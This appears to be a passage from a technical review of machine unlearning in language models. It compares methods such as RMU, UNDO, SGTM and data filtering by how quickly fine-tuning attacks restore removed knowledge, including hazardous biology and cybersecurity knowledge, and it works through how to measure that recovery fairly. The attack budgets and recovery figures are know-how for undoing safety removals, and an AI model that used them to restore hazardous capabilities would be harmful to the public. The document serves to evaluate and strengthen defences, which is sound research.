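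Lee and colleagues varied little besides the learning rate in their search. In these two settings, they kept the optimizer, batch size and type of attack data fixed, so $P^*$ is a lower bound on what a good attacker could recover in a given number of steps. The attacks were still heavy by the standards of the field. The language attack used about 8 million tokens of Korean, close to 1% of what the unmodified model had originally seen. The arithmetic attack used about 2 million tokens, a quarter of them multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues report that even the never-exposed model reached about 50% accuracy under the arithmetic attack. That isn't surprising with at most 800 problems to learn, and it shows how much of any other model's recovery could be new learning from the attack data.

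### Training a fresh network on an unlearned model

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. Developers already use it to turn a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. The fresh copy suggests that distillation could also keep unwanted knowledge out of the new model, but a developer who had a never-exposed model to copy would release that model instead. Lee and colleagues therefore distill an ordinary unlearned model. Their method, Unlearn-and-Distill, first applies GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU to the unmodified model, then trains a randomly initialised network of the same size to match the unlearned model's outputs.

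The first stage takes very little compute. In arithmetic, ten steps of MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. The second stage takes about as much compute as training the original model. With all three methods and in both settings, the distilled networks relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and some of their relearning curves came close to the never-exposed model's.

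RMU in arithmetic was the weakest case. The distilled network resisted relearning better than its teacher, but much less than the never-exposed model. The teacher was poor at both retaining and unlearning, with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the problems it should have unlearned. Lee and colleagues think the teacher's quality limits what distillation can do. This is plausible, but one poor result out of six combinations is weak evidence for a general rule.

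Distillation can also pass on knowledge that the teacher's answers don't show, because the student learns from all the teacher's probabilities, not only its top choice. In Lee and colleagues' online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers gives the example of a company with data centres in two places, one of which should stay secret. A developer deletes every sentence about the secret one, then distils a teacher that has learned both locations. Given a harmless sentence about the other data centre, the teacher assigns some probability to each location, so the student learns both. The teacher in this example hasn't been through unlearning, but one that has may leak knowledge in the same way. The team tried to remove a small story-writing model's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into another model. The student was vulnerable to relearning, whereas a model trained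 on filtered stories would not have been.

A commenter named Fabien interpreted RMU as a rule that outputs noise when the text looks harmful and otherwise leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. He argued that a student distilled from such a model learns nothing useful from the text that triggers the noise, so the unlearned teacher in effect acts as a filter. The researchers replied that small differences in the teacher's outputs on harmless text probably matter too. Neither side had run the experiment, and Fabien put his own confidence at about 60%.

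If he is right, the distilled network is a filtered model, and it counts as never exposed only to the extent that its teacher recognises the forget set. Korean is about the easiest forget set to recognise, since no reader would confuse it with English. Dangerous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology, so a teacher may recognise it much less reliably. Stories with and without trees are probably more like the biology case than Korean and English are.

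### UNDO and its robustness score

Random weights are one extreme. Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student somewhere between the unlearned model and a random network, in the hope of paying for less training. They call the method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. After unlearning, it damages every weight matrix according to

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

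where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $N$ is random noise of the kind that normally initialises a new network. The number $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to give up, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ the network is entirely random, and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill. The damaged network then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the training data once.

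The main comparison with other methods used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Each new weight is then 0.4 times the old one plus 0.06 times a fresh random one, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights rather than from noise. This agrees with the team's finding that $\beta$ usually made little difference. UNDO resembles Siddiqui and colleagues' Weight Distortion, except that UNDO uses the unlearned model's outputs to guide the repair.

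More damage gave more resistance to relearning and took longer to repair. For Korean, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 was enough to slow relearning noticeably, while multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* treats damage as necessary but not sufficient for robust removal, and predicts that the required amount will vary with the model and the content.

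To compare settings, Lee and colleagues score UNDO on a scale with the unlearned model at one end and the never-exposed model at the other:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearn only}}}{P_{\text{data filtering}} - P_{\text{unlearn only}}}$$

Each $P$ is performance on the forget set after the attack, and "data filtering" is the never-exposed model, whose filter was perfect by construction. Take 50% for that model in arithmetic, as they report, and invent the other two values. If the unlearned model climbs back to 86% and UNDO's reaches 68%, the score is

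$$\frac{68 - 86}{50 - 86} = \frac{-18}{-36} = 0.5$$

so UNDO has closed half of the gap. A score of 1 wouldn't mean that the attack failed. The attacker would still get half of the multiplications and divisions right, just as with a model that had never seen any.

An evaluator without the never-exposed model might instead compare against a perfectly resistant one that stays at 0%. The same curves would then give (68 − 86)/(0 − 86), or 0.21, and UNDO would look much worse because it failed to prevent learning that no removal could prevent. The score also depends on the attack budget. If the attack runs long enough, all three models approach the same level, and the ratio becomes one small difference divided by another.

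Lee and colleagues claim that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matches the never-exposed model's resistance to relearning with 60–80% of the compute and needs labels on only 0.01% of the training data.

The compute figure is the number of training steps for UNDO divided by the number for the never-exposed model. Each distillation step also has to run the teacher, which adds about a third to the operations when teacher and student are the same size. In arithmetic, where both kinds of training used the same batch size, 60–80% of the steps would therefore be roughly 80–107% of the operations. The ratio also leaves out the training of the unmodified model. That is fair if the developer discovers the problem only after training it, but a developer who foresees the problem would do better to filter the data and train once.

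Even a score of about 0.5 took about 30% as much training as the never-exposed model, which Fabien called "brutally expensive" in the discussion. He had hoped for near-perfect removal at 1%. He had also expected full distillation to take a tenth as much training as the original model, and the researchers were surprised that it took about as much. They suspect they trained their original models too briefly, which would make distillation look long by comparison, and they advise against treating the percentages as hard numbers. The percentage could be lower for a model trained much longer.

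The difference in labeling between unlearning and filtering is smaller than 0.01% against 100% suggests. As Fabien pointed out, a developer could label a small sample, train a classifier on it and let the classifier label the rest. The researchers' better argument for unlearning is that developers can test and adjust the unlearned model before starting the compute-intensive distillation. With filtering, they can't see the effect until the training run is over. But testing before distillation can only examine the teacher's outputs, which the story-writing model suggests may not be enough.

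UNDO clearly beat the methods that need less compute in both small settings. Two of those methods were designed to resist relearning. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights where small changes have little effect, and RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal activations on the forget set. Several methods looked good before the relearning attack but lost much of their advantage after 40 steps and more after 500. UNDO kept most of its resistance throughout.

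### Gemma-2-2B, without the baseline

Lee and colleagues then moved to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters that Google had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. The forget set was hazardous knowledge, measured with the biology and cybersecurity parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark. Nobody had trained a copy of Gemma-2-2B without the hazardous material, so this test has no never-exposed model to compare against.

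The attacks were more varied than before, with seven configurations that combined different data, question formats and text lengths, each at several learning rates. In some, the attacker first shrank the weights by 5%, a mild version of UNDO's own treatment, and RepNoise was especially vulnerable to this shrinking. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning in biology and in cybersecurity.

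It did so with a much weaker dose of damage, $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, because the team couldn't repair anything stronger. They had 300 million tokens for distillation, or 0.015% of what Google had used. In the small settings, $\alpha = 0.6$ had needed about 35% of the training text for language and 20% for arithmetic. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that served as the retain-set test, shows the difficulty:

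| Damage ($\alpha$) | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so the score in the last row is what guessing would get. The setting that did so well on Korean removed all of this model's measurable ability on MMLU.

Lee and colleagues report that the UNDO models scored "4.88% lower" on MMLU on average. This must mean percentage points, because a drop of 4.88% of the original score would be only 2.7 points, while the table shows a drop of six at the same $\alpha$. Since guessing would score 25%, a loss of 4.88 points is about a sixth of what the original model had above chance. The other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability on this model, and UNDO lost the clear lead it had in the small settings. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little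 distillation and expect a company with its own training data and more compute to do better, which may well be right, though they haven't shown it.

The Gemma results still support a ranking, which needs no baseline. Under the attacks tried, UNDO's models relearned more slowly than the unlearned models they started from, and readers can weigh that delay against the points lost on MMLU. The result with the two copies also holds in part, because two networks that behave alike but relearn at different speeds are enough to show that similar behavior doesn't guarantee similar resistance to relearning. No third relearning curve is needed for that, although Lee and colleagues did need a never-exposed model for the copies to imitate.

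The claim to match filtering does not extend to Gemma, where the robustness score can't be calculated because one of its three numbers is missing. It is also unclear how much of the slower relearning comes from missing knowledge and how much from the model having become worse at learning in general, a real possibility given its lower MMLU score. Training another Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens without the hazardous text would test this directly. That kind of training costs far more for larger models, so their developers usually have to use a substitute.

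## Fictitious authors: separating what the attack recovers from what it teaches

Few researchers can train a second Gemma-2-2B for one comparison, but they can avoid the need by building the forget set from facts that could not have appeared in any model's original training data. TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024, does this with 200 invented authors, each with 20 question-and-answer pairs (4,000 in all). *UnlearningSoup* (2026) lists the standard forget sets, which cover 2, 10 or 20 authors.

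### A baseline for the price of a short fine-tuning run

*Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that no language model knows the answers at first, so experimenters have to teach a model the answers before it can unlearn them. Fine-tuning one copy of an ordinary model on all 200 authors gives the unmodified model, and fine-tuning another copy on only 180 of them gives a never-exposed model for the other 20. Each run uses only a few thousand short texts.

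Any model released before the benchmark is also never-exposed, and it needs no extra training. It is a slightly different control, though, because the retain-trained model has learned the phrasing of TOFU answers from 3,600 examples and the older model has not.

Models that never saw the fictitious authors still score above zero on questions about them. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024), Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on all the data scored 0.95 on the forget set by ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording a model reproduces. The version trained only on the retain set scored 0.42, presumably because much of a TOFU answer repeats the question or uses stock phrases. An unlearned model that scores 0.42 therefore matches the baseline, and one that scores 0.2 is below it.

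TOFU's own test, forget quality, also uses the retain-trained model. For each forget-set question, it measures how probable a model finds wrong answers relative to a right one. It then compares the distributions of these ratios in the unlearned and retain-trained models with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) describes. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test did not detect a difference between the models. This is easier to achieve with a small forget set, because the test has less data. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes one method that passed only because its model had collapsed. Forget quality also measures only outputs before any attack. The exposed copy in Lee, Foote and colleagues' experiment matched its never-exposed model almost exactly, so it would probably pass a test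 of this kind, but it still relearned much faster.

The baseline takes little compute to train, but it has drawbacks. The facts enter the model in a short fine-tuning run at the end of its training, so results on TOFU may not carry over to knowledge that a model absorbed from thousands of documents during pretraining. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) adds that GPT-4 wrote the TOFU texts, and that information leaking from GPT-4 may keep the retain-trained model from being a perfect gold standard. Facts about an invented author can still be partly predictable. For example, if GPT-4 tends to give a novelist born in Seoul a Korean name, a model can guess the birthplace from the name.

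### Gains in a model with nothing to recover

Feng and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from the attack itself. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten per fictitious author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before the benchmark, on 100, 200 or 500 of them for five epochs. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, even though it had no knowledge of these authors to recover.

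The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't list the numbers. The chart's axis is labeled from 47.5% to 60% in steps of 2.5 points, so every value lies between 45% and 62.5%, and the gain is less than 17.5 points. This means Phi-1.5 scored at least 45% before any fine-tuning. If each question had four options, that is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, and many of the answers must have been guessable without knowing the author.

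Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations between the questions, but they don't identify them. Fine-tuning could teach the model to answer with a letter, or to pick longer or more specific options if those tend to be correct. It could also teach patterns in GPT-4's fiction, such as which professions it gives to authors' parents. None of this requires any information about the person in the question.

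The gain may have a simpler cause. Feng and colleagues say that the questions concern distinct people, but they don't report dividing the questions by author. With ten questions per author, a random draw of 500 would include at least one question about roughly 94% of the authors. Some of the gain could then come from facts about the same person, for instance when one question gives an author's genre and another asks for a book title. Holding out whole authors would settle this. Either way, the attack taught the model something that helped it on the test.

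Now suppose an unlearned model goes through the same fine-tuning and its accuracy rises by the same amount. A researcher without a control would probably report that the unlearning had failed and that a few hundred questions from the retain set had restored the model's knowledge of the forgotten authors. This mistake is less likely when the attack uses retain data than when it uses the forget set, but the Phi-1.5 result shows that it can still happen.

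The format of the attack data also matters. In another experiment, on hazardous biology from WMDP, Feng and colleagues attacked one model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned from full documents. They fine-tuned each model on retain data in both formats, and relearning tended to need fewer samples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. However, the two models were also unlearned with different methods. The first used negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to avoid its forget-set answers, and the second used RMU. Models unlearned with NPO might relearn more easily from questions, and those unlearned with RMU from documents, whichever format they had unlearned from.

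The method of scoring answers can also change the conclusion. The attacked biology models regained the unmodified model's accuracy when Feng and colleagues took the most probable letter as the answer. When they compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead, accuracy did not recover in the same way, particularly for the NPO models. So part of the apparent recovery may have been skill at choosing letters.

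Training on data with a similar format can also help an attacker recover what a model learned before unlearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, data that shared the sentence structure of the TOFU forget set brought back forgotten keywords better than data on the same topic. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the topical data restored nothing even over many relearning steps, while the structurally similar data restored keywords within a few updates. A large effect of format therefore doesn't show whether an attack teaches the model new information or revives what it had learned. Running the same attack on a model that never saw the data can help to separate the two.

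### Subtracting the control's gain

The simplest correction subtracts what the attack did for a model with nothing to recover:

$$\text{estimated recovery} = (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})$$

As an invented example, suppose an attack raises the unlearned model's score, $U$, from 46% to 58% and the never-exposed model's score, $N$, from 47% to 56%. The unlearned model gained 12 points, but the never-exposed model gained 9 even though it had no knowledge of the data to recover, so only 3 points are evidence of recovery.

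Others divide one gain by the other, as Mandal and Gottwald did with their image generators. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) use the ratio to judge the unlearning tests themselves in *OpenUnlearning*, a software library for unlearning experiments. They take models that a test has classed as unlearned, fine-tune them on the forget set, and divide the retain-trained model's gain by each model's gain, capping the result at 1. ROUGE scored 0.48 because many models that had passed it relearned faster than the retain-trained model.

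Capping the ratio at 1 hides any model that gains less than the never-exposed one. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, object that this rewards a model whose score stays low only because its writing has deteriorated. Their version lowers the score for a difference in either direction:

$$R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}} - \Delta_{\text{never-exposed}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}| + |\Delta_{\text{never-exposed}}|}$$

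Here $\Delta$ is a model's gain. If the never-exposed model gains 0.010 and the unlearned one 0.005, the capped ratio is a perfect 1, while $R$ is 0.67. The lower $R$ agrees with treating negative savings as a sign of damage or interference. Under their formula, after one pass through the forget set, ROUGE scored 0.20 and extraction strength, the measure that Chen and colleagues use, scored 0.77. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends the comparison to models that handle images as well as text, and gives the unlearned and retain-trained models the same data and training budget.

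When the control barely changes, subtraction still works, but readers can learn very little from a ratio because its numerator or denominator is close to zero. This often happens when the attack uses retain data, since the retain-trained model has already trained on that data.

Another way to avoid teaching the model anything is to test it without training. Lee, Kim and Jo run the unmodified model on a question about a forgotten author and replace its internal activations at one layer with those of the model under test. If those activations carry the fact, the unmodified model can still produce it. If they don't, the correct answer becomes less probable, and the score compares that drop with the drop caused by the never-exposed model's activations. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as it is from the never-exposed model. On the one-billion-parameter Llama,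 models trained without 10% and 50% of the forget set scored 0.153 and 0.496. This is a good check on the scale, but the score doesn't show how long an attacker would need to recover the knowledge.

### The same attack on all the models

Chen and colleagues attacked a retain-trained model and three unlearned ones, and varied the attack. All four were versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and the forget set was 20 TOFU authors. Of the three unlearned models, one was made with RMU, one with NPO, and one with their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP). FRP sets 3% of the weights in some layers to zero, choosing weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

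Their extraction score measures how much of an answer the evaluator has to give away:

$$\text{extraction score} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the correct answer in tokens, and $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model completes the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer, it scores 0.25. The never-exposed model began at 0.060, so on average it could complete only about the last 6% of an answer.

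All the attacks below used both the forget and retain sets. AdamW, Adagrad and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) are optimizers, and each epoch covers all 4,000 pairs.

| Attack (optimizer, learning rate, epochs) | Never-exposed | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| SGD, 0.0001, 1 | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Adagrad, 0.0001, 1 | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
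| AdamW, 0.0001, 1 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| AdamW, 0.00002, 1 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| AdamW, 0.00001, 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| AdamW, 0.00001, 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| AdamW, 0.00001, 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

With SGD, every model finished within 0.006 of where it started, so the RMU model recovered no more than the never-exposed one. But one epoch of AdamW, at a tenth of the learning rate, took the same RMU model to 0.461. The SGD attack was too weak to bring back either removed or suppressed knowledge, so a researcher who ran only that attack might mistake suppression for removal. SGD usually needs much higher learning rates than AdamW, so a better-tuned SGD attack might well have worked.

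A never-exposed model can't reveal this problem, because it is supposed to recover nothing. The experiment also needs a model that still holds the knowledge and visibly recovers it when the attack works. Here, the model treated with RMU happened to serve that purpose. Chen and colleagues disregarded any setting in which no method's score rose by at least 0.10, which left eight effective attacks. That rule works only if at least one method is weak. If every method had removed the knowledge completely, the rule would have excluded every attack, so it would be safer to include a deliberately superficial method each time.

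An attack can also be too destructive. AdamW at a rate of 0.0001 left all four models between 0.109 and 0.134, and NPO and the never-exposed model both gained 0.049. Subtracting one gain from the other would put NPO's recovery at zero. But at 0.00002, the NPO model gained 0.174 and the never-exposed model only 0.043, so NPO did have something to recover. The higher rate damaged the models too much for the difference to appear, cutting general utility from 0.568 to 0.442 for NPO and from 0.593 to 0.446 for the never-exposed model.

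The choice of attack data made a large difference too. The NPO model started at 0.085 and reached 0.097 after an epoch on the retain set, 0.093 on the forget set and 0.137 on both. Training on paraphrases of the forget set left it at 0.084. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attack is strong when it has access to the forgotten examples. The length of the attack probably matters as well, since an epoch covers 400 pairs on the forget set and 4,000 on both sets.

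Models learn more new information during longer attacks. After one epoch, the never-exposed model had gained 0.008 and NPO had gained 0.052, so about 15% of NPO's gain could be new learning. After ten epochs, the never-exposed model had gained 0.305 and NPO 0.735, and that share had grown to 41%.

Subtraction goes wrong when a score reaches its ceiling. RMU's estimated recovery falls from 0.835 after five epochs to 0.659 after ten because its score had reached 0.999 and had no room to rise, while the never-exposed model was still learning. Measuring savings avoids this problem if the target is below the ceiling. With a target of 0.365, the never-exposed model's level after ten epochs, RMU needed at most one epoch. Interpolation between the published points gives about 4.5 epochs for NPO and 5.5 for FRP, so the savings are at least 0.9 for RMU, about 0.55 for NPO and about 0.45 for FRP. With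 a target of 0.126, the never-exposed model's level after five epochs, savings rise to at least 0.8 for NPO and about 0.77 for FRP.

Comparing gains can also overstate recovery when the unlearned model starts below the never-exposed one. In a separate test on the same 20 authors, gradient ascent reduced a model's utility to zero and its extraction score to 0.033. An attack with retain data raised the score to 0.392, while the never-exposed model went from 0.060 to 0.059. Subtracting the gains gives a recovery of 0.360, but 0.027 of that only brought the unlearned model up to the never-exposed model's starting score. Comparing the final scores gives 0.333, which is the better estimate here because the two models finished with nearly equal utility. The error could be much larger on a multiple-choice test, where a collapsed model would start near 25% and a never-exposed one might start at 45%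 or more.

The older type of control, a model like Phi-1.5, has to learn the TOFU format during the attack, but an unlearned model may still know it. Subtracting the control's whole gain would then hide some real recovery. The retain-trained model is the better control because it has already learned the format.

FRP finished with the lowest extraction score of the three methods under every effective attack, but pruning had cut its utility to 0.405 before any attack. Chen and colleagues therefore compared FRP and RMU models of similar utility, and FRP's gains were still 1.9 to 4.9 times smaller, which supports ranking it above RMU. FRP still relearned much faster than the never-exposed model, and since damage tends to slow relearning, this comparison may understate how much knowledge the pruned model kept.

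## Biology in a Wikipedia model: fifty steps against three hundred and fifty

Unlike TOFU's invented facts, most knowledge that a developer would want to remove enters a model during its original training. In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested removing such knowledge from a language model small enough to train several times. The model has 254 million parameters and learned from English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. The forget set is biology, which makes up 3.7% of those tokens. Biology stands in for dangerous knowledge because models this small do too badly on tests such as WMDP for the scores to mean much.

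Shilov and colleagues trained one model on all the text, two on filtered text, and one with their own method, selective gradient masking (SGTM). They made a fifth by applying RMU to the model trained on all the text.

### Confining biology to weights that a developer can delete

After each batch, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to make to each weight. SGTM discards some of those adjustments. Before training starts, the developer reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each of the model's 16 layers. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and the hidden units process each token separately. Training then treats each text according to its label.

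| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | All | Reserved only |
| A random tenth of the rest | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| The other nine-tenths | All | All |

Once training is over, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The training in the second row prepares the model for this by having it predict some ordinary text without those weights. Otherwise, the model might come to depend on them for everything.

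The third row includes some biology by accident. Wikipedia's classifier scores each article on many topics, and Shilov and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring topic. An article on malaria might therefore count as medicine even if half of it describes a parasite's life cycle. SGTM relies on an effect called absorption to handle such text. Once the model handles biology mainly through the reserved weights, unlabelled biology should mostly adjust those weights too, and deleting them will remove what the model learned from it.

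Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the forget set. With all masking switched off, Spanish text adjusted the reserved weights much more strongly than English text. The difference was slight in the other weights. They suspect that the direction of an adjustment also matters, but they measured only its size.

The SGTM model processes all the biology data but doesn't learn it well, so it is neither a never-exposed model nor one that learned biology well and then lost it. Before the deletion, its biology loss was no better than ordinary training on all the data would reach with 15% of the compute. A looser version, which let biology data adjust more of the network, raised that figure to 70% but kept more biology after the deletion. The relearning results below are for the strict version, so some of its resistance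 may come from having learned little biology to begin with.

### Two filters, neither of them perfect

The weak filter removes every article labelled biology. The strict filter also removes articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the other topics most likely to contain biology. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unmodified one, with more of the remaining text replacing what was removed. Lee, Foote and colleagues' Korean experiment did not match total training in this way.

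The weak filter leaves some biology in neighbouring articles, so a model trained on its output probably relearns biology faster than one that saw none. The strict filter removes more biology but also removes chemistry and medicine, which would help a model learn biology. If a model trained on the strictly filtered data relearns slowly, the missing background could be part of the reason.

To make losses easier to interpret, Shilov and colleagues trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted curves relating compute to loss. They used these curves to estimate how much compute ordinary training would need to reach each model's loss. The table shows how much each estimate differs from the unmodified model's compute before any attack.

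| Model | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| SGTM | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |

SGTM appears to remove the most biology, and it keeps more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. It is the only one of the three that is worse than the unmodified model at general knowledge. This matters for the attack because damaged models can relearn slowly.

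### The attack and its two readings

The attacker adjusts all the weights, training on an even mixture of biology and other text. The target level is the unmodified model's biology loss. Each step contains about 260,000 biology tokens and as many of other text. (A step this large can't be compared directly with a step in an attack that uses smaller batches.)

| Model | Steps to target | Biology tokens | Savings against weak filter | Savings against strict filter |
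|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 0 | 0.07 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | −0.08 | 0 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | −0.08 | 0 |

SGTM's model takes 350 steps to relearn biology, seven times as many as RMU's, and Shilov and colleagues put this comparison in their summary. A model trained on strictly filtered text also takes 350. The comparison with RMU would matter to a developer choosing between the two methods, though they require very different amounts of work. RMU needed 250 short steps on a finished model, while SGTM has to be in place from the start of training.

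The comparison with the filters comes closer to showing whether any biology is left. RMU spares the attacker about 85% of the work of teaching biology to a filtered model, so most of it has presumably stayed in the weights. SGTM spares the attacker nothing at this target level. A sevenfold advantage over RMU is therefore about as much as complete removal could have achieved. (The gap between RMU and filtering is smaller for medical knowledge.)

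The choice of filter hardly changes RMU's savings, and the difference between the filters may be smaller than it looks. Every step count in the table is a multiple of 25. If the researchers tested the models once every 25 steps, the step counts for the weak and strict filters are only one test apart, and RMU's model may have reached the target anywhere from step 26 to step 50. Its savings would then be between 0.85 and 0.93.

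On the chip assumed in the earlier worked example, which sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the attack on RMU would take about 100 seconds and the attack on SGTM about 12 minutes. These times are short more because the model is small than because the methods are weak.

### How much text it takes to learn a missing subject

English Wikipedia contains about 137 million biology tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion). The 92 million tokens used to attack SGTM and the strict filter are equivalent to two-thirds of that total, and the 13 million used to attack RMU are equivalent to about a tenth. The difference would matter to an attacker who had to collect the text, but anyone can download Wikipedia.

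The unmodified model was trained on more than 137 million biology tokens, because training went through the corpus more than once. It trained for 9,689 steps on batches of 512 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, which comes to 5.08 billion tokens, or 1.37 passes through the corpus. About 188 million of those tokens would have been biology.

A filtered model therefore reached the same biology loss with slightly less than half the biology text that the unmodified model had needed. It had already been trained on English and many other subjects, including chemistry and medicine in the case of the weak filter's model. Biology also made up half of every batch in the attack, compared with 3.7% in the original training run. The whole attack, including the other text, took no more than 3.6% as many steps as that run.

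Ebbinghaus measured savings against the first learning. With that baseline, the filtered models would show savings in biology tokens of 0.51 to 0.55, even though a filter had kept biology from them, and RMU's savings would rise to 0.93. These figures would combine leftover biology with everything else that makes biology easier to learn.

### A shorter attack gives another winner

SGTM and strict filtering tied at the end of the attack, but SGTM's model had the higher biology loss for the first 150 steps, or about 39 million biology tokens. A researcher who stopped after 100 steps, or who set an easier target that both models reached within those 150 steps, would find that SGTM resists relearning better than strict filtering. This lead matters against an attacker with little text, but not against one who wants the unmodified model's full ability.

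Short attack budgets are common. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed GRAM, a successor to SGTM that gives each restricted subject its own removable module, and tested it on models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their attack used 512 sequences from the removed subject, about half a million tokens, which is the amount the attack on the Wikipedia model uses in two steps. GRAM resisted the attack about as well as data filtering, while a model unlearned with MaxEnt recovered nearly to the level of the unmodified model.

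That is strong evidence against MaxEnt, since even a small attack undid it. It is weaker evidence that GRAM matches filtering, because the Wikipedia curves changed order long after the first half-million tokens. Roland and colleagues describe their budget as a model of a limited adversary, and expect larger attacks to restore some of the knowledge even in filtered models.

They also express a model's loss as a compute ratio, which is the fraction of training after which the unmodified model had reached the same loss. They describe the ideal ratio for a removed subject as 0, but a model that never saw the subject can score far above that. In a test on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, presumably because they have so much in common with the other stories. GRAM scored 0.61. The never-exposed model's score shows that GRAM had little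 or nothing left to remove, even though 0.61 is far from 0.

The ratio can also hide growth in what a model knows. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, larger models fell further behind their unmodified counterparts on virology after removal, but they were still better at it than smaller models.

### Checking whether the model is merely worse

SGTM's model has slightly less general knowledge than the unmodified model and clearly less than the filtered ones. If this alone slowed its relearning, the tie with strict filtering would be little evidence of removal. To check, Shilov and colleagues ran the same attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, choosing those whose general loss was closest to SGTM's. They used the checkpoint from step 8,500 for the weak filter and the one from step 8,000 for the strict filter. Both were slightly worse than SGTM's model at general knowledge.

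SGTM's model reached the target in about as many steps as the undertrained weak-filter model. It resisted relearning more than the undertrained strict-filter model, but only for roughly the first 100 steps. Since both filtered models had the same loss of general ability, that loss doesn't seem to explain SGTM's resistance.

At equal general ability, SGTM still matches the weak filter but may no longer match the strict one. However, the check does not equalise knowledge of neighbouring subjects, where SGTM's model falls between the two filtered ones. The saved copies were also taken partway through training, before the learning rate had finished its planned decline, which could affect how fast they learn.

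During relearning, the biology loss of SGTM's model fell faster at first than that of the undertrained weak-filter model, and then the two losses followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM erased some of the biology only superficially and the rest more deeply. A model can therefore show zero savings and still retain a small remnant of the knowledge if it also starts from a higher loss.

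SGTM's higher starting loss could reflect either damage to the model or more thorough removal of biology. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) applied three unlearning methods to models trained on the same Wikipedia data. They stopped each run once biology loss exceeded that of a filtered model by a small margin, on the view that any further rise reflects damage to the model. By this rule, SGTM's extra biology loss would count as damage. But the filters miss some biology, so a model that never saw any should have a higher loss than a filtered one, and SGTM may have removed what the filters left in.

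A lead caused by superficial damage should disappear early in an attack, while one caused by better removal should still be present at the target. SGTM's lead over the strict filter disappeared less than halfway through, which suggests that damage explains most of it. Its lead over the weak filter lasted to the end, but it was only 25 steps and disappeared once general ability was equal. However, two precautions make crude damage less likely. Before measuring loss, Shilov and colleagues fitted a correction for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, to undo abnormally low probabilities that the deletion might have caused. They also confirmed that the higher loss was spread over many tokens and didn't come from a few extreme ones.

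### Costs above the filtered model's

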